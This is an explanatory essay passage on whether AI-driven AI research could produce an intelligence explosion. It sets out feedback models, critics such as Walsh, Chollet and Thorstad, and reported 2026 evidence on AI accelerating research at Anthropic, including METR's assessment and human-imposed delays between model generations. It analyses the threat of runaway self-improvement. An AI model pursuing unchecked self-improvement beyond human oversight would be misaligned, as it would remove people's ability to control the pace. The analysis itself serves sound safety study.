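Different definitions cannot explain all of the 18 years between Metaculus's later date and the experts' date, because different people answered. Metaculus's users may be more optimistic about AI. The institute has said that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert substantially underestimates progress. But "every occupation" is a very strict requirement for a machine with uneven abilities. A system that beat nearly all lawyers, accountants and programmers would still fail if it were only an average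 therapist.

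## Would AI research done by AI lead to sudden, self-sustaining progress?

A system that is only an average therapist could still be excellent at AI research, so sudden self-improvement, the last claim in the popular picture, would not require machines to match people at everything. I. J. Good's 1965 argument, by contrast, started from a machine that surpasses people at all intellectual work. Because designing machines is intellectual work, he argued, that machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still, until an "intelligence explosion" left human intelligence far behind.

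I. J. Good's argument that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow establishes only that each machine can improve on the last. An explosion also depends on how large the improvements are and how long each one takes.

### Why the improvements might shrink

Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, objected in *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016) that improvement may bring diminishing returns. For example, a machine that scores 100 on some scale of ability might design a successor that scores 150, which designs one that scores 175, and so on, with each gain half the size of the last. Every machine would be better than the one before, but none would ever reach 200.

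Halving is only an assumption, and the gains might shrink more slowly or even grow. A limit also matters less if it is far above human ability. *Why the technological singularity by AGI may never happen*, a forum post by hippke, argued that computation has a minimum energy cost and that intelligence rises less than proportionally with computation, so a few more points of intelligence might take ten times the power. One commenter replied that a process that stopped after ten doublings beyond human intelligence would still count as a singularity. hippke answered that intelligence might level off just above the human range. Nobody knows where the limit is, but it would be a strange coincidence if evolution had stopped just short of it.

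François Chollet, who devised the ARC-AGI puzzles, argued in *The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion* (2017) that intelligence depends on a body, an environment and a culture as well as a brain. Children who grow up without human contact do not develop normal abilities, even if their brains are healthy. Most of what an educated adult can do comes from language, books and tools that other people made. No clever person has ever designed a better brain alone, and Chollet saw no reason to think a clever machine could. Civilisation does improve itself, but he thought its progress was roughly linear even though the resources going into science had grown exponentially.

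This is a good argument against a single machine redesigning itself in isolation. It is weaker against an AI company, whose systems already have the books and tools and can work in very large numbers. Brains matter as well as surroundings, since a chimpanzee raised in a human home does not learn algebra. Even if improvement comes from civilisation as a whole, adding millions of artificial researchers might speed it up a great deal.

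In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad argued that an intelligence explosion requires growth in machine intelligence to keep accelerating until machines are far more intelligent than people. He thought such a strong claim needed strong evidence, and found that its defenders had offered little. One of his reasons for doubt is that good ideas become harder to find. The economist Nicholas Bloom and his colleagues estimated that keeping up the usual rate of improvement in computer chips had come to require more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s.

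Thorstad is right that people who predict sudden, self-sustaining progress have to provide the evidence for it. But the chip industry kept growing exponentially for decades because it kept hiring more researchers. If AI systems do the research, better AI might provide the extra researchers, so anyone making a prediction has to compare how quickly ideas get harder to find with how quickly AI adds research effort.

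### A simple model of the feedback

Let S be the quality of AI software, measured by how little computation it needs for a given result. If S doubles, the same result takes half the computation. Let R be the amount of research effort. Economists often use a model in which

growth rate of S = c · R^λ · S^(−β),

where c is a constant. The exponent λ describes how much extra effort helps. If λ is 1, twice the effort gives twice the growth rate, and if it is lower, some of the effort goes to waste, for instance because two teams do the same experiment. The exponent β describes how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 1, software that is twice as good is twice as hard to improve by another 1 per cent.

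With a fixed number of human researchers, growth slows as S rises. Now suppose AI does the research, and R rises in proportion to S because better software lets the same chips run more AI researchers. Then

growth rate of S = c · S^(λ−β),

and growth speeds up only if λ exceeds β. Each doubling takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the last. The table assumes that β is 1 and that the first doubling takes a year.

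| | λ = 0.8 | λ = 1 | λ = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each doubling, compared with the last | 15% longer | the same | 13% shorter |
| Time for 5 doublings (32 times better) | 6.7 years | 5 years | 3.9 years |
| Time for 10 doublings (about 1,000 times) | 20 years | 10 years | 5.8 years |
| Time for 20 doublings (about a million times) | 101 years | 20 years | 7.2 years |

If λ is 1.2, the formula gives infinitely good software after about 7.7 years. That can't happen, so the model must fail before then. But it shows that a small difference in λ separates an explosion from a slowdown, and that even an explosion may not look sudden at first. After almost four years, the accelerating version is only about a year ahead of steady growth. *When AI Builds AI*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, similarly warns that an intelligence explosion may be hard to detect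 or rule out in advance.

The chip example also shows that, in this model, ideas can get harder to find without ruling out an explosion. Over the roughly four decades that Bloom and his colleagues studied, the number of transistors on a chip doubled about 20 times, while research effort doubled only about four times. For growth to stay constant at those rates, λ has to be about five times β. If research effort had risen in proportion to the number of transistors, progress would have accelerated enormously. Research effort rose more slowly because a chip with more transistors does not do research by itself.

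### When experiments need scarce chips

AI researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. Suppose research effort combines AI labour N with computing power for experiments E:

R = N^a · E^(1−a),

where a is between 0 and 1. If N rises with S but the company cannot get more chips, growth speeds up only if a × λ exceeds β. Take the accelerating case from the table, with λ at 1.2 and β at 1, and suppose labour and computing power matter equally, so a is ½. Then a × λ is only 0.6, and each doubling takes 32 per cent longer than the last.

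In a stricter version, no amount of thinking can replace an experiment. Once all the chips are in use, extra AI researchers do not speed up progress, and if β is 1, each doubling takes twice as long as the last.

However, better software can also reduce the computation each experiment needs. If it halves that amount, the same chips can run twice as many experiments, and the original condition returns. This works only if researchers can learn what they need to know about large models from small experiments. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) discusses evidence that past improvements in training methods helped large models much more than small ones. If that is inherent to the methods, better ideas may be of little use until a company has more chips. But researchers may instead have concentrated on methods for large models because they expected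 more chips to arrive, in which case they could look for different methods if the supply stopped growing.

Companies can also spend the revenue from better AI on more hardware, within financial and physical limits. This creates another feedback loop, though building a data centre takes much longer than changing a program.

### Is the feedback strong enough yet?

Companies and journalists use "recursive self-improvement" to mean several different things. According to an informal note for METR (2026), which shares two authors with the paper, some people mean any feedback from AI to AI research, while others mean growth faster than exponential or research without any people. Logan Kilpatrick of Google said in September 2026 that the company was seeing early signs of recursive self-improvement, which would be unremarkable if he meant any such feedback but alarming if he meant research without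 people.

Cunningham and colleagues therefore ask whether there is self-sustaining acceleration, in which AI capabilities grow ever faster even if the number of staff and chips stays the same. Their model is an extended version of the one above, and they measure capabilities with the Epoch Capabilities Index. Acceleration sustains itself if the product of three quantities is greater than 1:

- **The return to research.** This is the growth rate of software efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort, and it corresponds to λ/β. Both have roughly tripled each year, so they put it at about 1.
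- **The effect of capabilities on research.** This is the proportional increase in research effort from one more point on the index. They have almost no direct evidence about it.
- **The effect of better software on capabilities.** They estimate this at about 6.5, which means that doubling software efficiency adds about 4.5 points to the index.

The condition holds if each additional point makes research about 15 per cent more productive, since 1 ÷ 6.5 is about 0.15. Doubling software efficiency then roughly doubles research effort, which is the assumption behind the table above.

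To estimate the actual figure, they start from February 2025, when there was no clear evidence that AI made software engineers faster. By the time of Claude Opus 4.8, the index had risen 16 points, and Anthropic engineers reported that Claude made them four times as productive. A fourfold increase over 16 points is about 9 per cent a point, since 1.09¹⁶ is about 4. The feedback was therefore too weak to sustain itself. If outside inputs had stopped growing and λ and β were both 1, each doubling of software quality would have taken about 35 per cent longer than the last.

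The engineers probably overestimated their gains, as Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge, so the true average may be even lower than 9 per cent. But that figure is an average over more than a year, and they think the effect is growing, so the latest models may do better. The threshold is also very uncertain. If the return to research were 2 instead of 1, the threshold would be about 8 per cent and the feedback would already be strong enough, but if the return were ½, the threshold would be about 31 per cent. The paper supports the view that, as far as anyone can tell, progress is not yet self-sustaining, but Cunningham and colleagues do not rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

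Such an acceleration might also be brief. Suppose training a model involves two processes that each take 50 hours, and AI can speed up only one of them. Making that process ten times as fast cuts the total from 100 hours to 55, but making it a thousand times as fast still leaves just over 50. Progress would be rapid for a while and then almost stop, unless AI learned to improve the other process too.

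*An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares AI that does AI research to a robot that picks the low apples and leaves the high ones. A contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible gives some support to this idea. The Decoder reports that 82 improvements had made the training 33 times as fast, and that a further 1 per cent improvement took people about 16 hours of work. METR gave six AI models an already highly optimised version and up to $10,000 each, and they made only small contributions. Better models might be able to make the harder improvements.

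An acceleration could also be narrow. AI research agents might become extremely good at work that a computer can check, such as making programs faster, without getting much better at running a hospital. Cunningham and colleagues consider this more likely in the near term than an acceleration in everything. It would be sudden and self-sustaining, but it would not produce AGI as popularly portrayed unless the research also led to better ways of learning everything else.

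### How much of the research does AI do?

Anthropic's R&D Automation Index uses a scale from Epoch AI that runs from level 0, where AI plays no part in a task, to level 5, where it works with no person involved. At level 3, AI does large parts of a task under close direction. At level 4, which Anthropic calls "leads", it can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that in August 2026 Claude led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1 per cent in February, and worked at level 3 or above on more than 90 per cent. It did not reach level 5 in any area that Anthropic measured.

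Anthropic reported these figures itself, basing them on internal records such as Slack messages and using its own models to rate the work. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* notes that the company acknowledges the risks of using AI to evaluate AI, and that no standard method exists. The index also measures who does the work, not how fast research advances. A laboratory could automate 26 per cent of its tasks and gain little if the remaining 74 per cent took as long as before.

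Anthropic also reported that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as between 2021 and 2024. But if writing code took half of a researcher's time and became eight times as fast, and nothing else changed, the researcher would finish a project only about 1.8 times as fast. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that people checking the code had become the bottleneck. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, estimated that coding agents had more than doubled each researcher's output, but he assumed the new code was as good as the old, and some of his colleagues disagree with him.

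Choosing what to work on may be harder to automate than writing code. Cunningham and colleagues cite an Anthropic comparison in which Claude Mythos Preview made better decisions about AI research than people 64 per cent of the time, up from 50 per cent for Claude models from 2025. These figures also come from the company, and choosing well between possible next steps is not the same as choosing a good research programme.

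### Has progress doubled in speed?

One threshold in Anthropic's safety policy is AI speeding up research enough to fit two years of progress into one. In August 2026 the company reported publicly that AI was making its research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a less confident private version of that report, with a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but still considered a figure above two plausible.

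Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in September that progress had sped up since the summer and that AI was increasingly building the next generation of AI.

METR then provided the first detailed outside assessment. Its staff spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and held about 15 interviews. They concluded in November that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) lists the main figures:

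| Estimate | Speed compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement | about 2 times, plausibly 1.3 to 3 |
| Growth on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same, with different choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| The same, including other developers' models | 1.4 times |

Much of the acceleration appears only in models that Anthropic had not released. According to thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, someone looking only at the public models could reasonably see one jump, at Mythos, and otherwise no change of pace. This helps explain why the public version of the Epoch index has risen fairly steadily since 2024.

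METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the acceleration. If progress is twice as fast as before, AI would have made it about 80 per cent faster, and other causes would account for the rest. METR thinks these other causes probably contributed to the start of the acceleration in late 2025. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes METR as confident that faster growth in training computation was not the cause.

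Outsiders cannot check most of this. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. METR saw no sign of major bottlenecks, but the redactions cover its analysis of them, the part most relevant to whether the acceleration will last. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defended the redactions in a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying that publishing the details could help other companies go faster. He agreed that AI was speeding up research but found it hard to say by how much.

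The most dramatic figure, a self-reported productivity gain, is among the least reliable. Staff using Anthropic's best internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive on average, twice the gain they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. If research effort had really doubled, Cunningham and colleagues' threshold would be met as long as the new model was less than about 4.5 index points better than Mythos 5. But people are poor judges of their own productivity. In a 2025 METR experiment, experienced programmers took 19 per cent longer with AI tools but believed the tools had made them 20 per cent faster. In May, METR (2026) criticised an earlier Anthropic staff survey for its small sample and question framing, and considered it little evidence about the overall risk.

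METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic's July models were already past the threshold. Within days, Anthropic changed its position, declaring in a stock-market filing on 10 November that it had met the threshold. This declaration was partly a forecast. According to the filing, as quoted in Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), the decision rested on "what we expect from future models" rather than on what the company had observed from current ones. The documentation for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated one day earlier, says that model had probably not met the threshold.

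Even a confirmed doubling would not be an intelligence explosion, because speed could double once and then stay level. Self-sustaining acceleration requires the speed to keep rising without more outside help, such as extra computing power, and AI companies were adding a lot of it. OpenAI said in July that the share of its research computing power used for internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. That growth cannot continue for long, because a share cannot exceed 100 per cent. To separate the effect of better AI from that of more computing power, a company could give similar teams different models but the same number of chips, and compare how much each team improved the next model.

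People can also slow the loop deliberately. Amodei wrote on 30 November that AI could not yet build its successor without people but might soon be able to. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, and that it bars each new model that advances the frontier from most work on future models for 14 days. Amodei wants a law extending this wait to between 60 and 90 days. With a 60-day wait, a company could put at most about six successive generations to work in a year. Progress could still be very fast, but the gap between generations could not shrink towards zero as it would in a runaway version of Good's argument.
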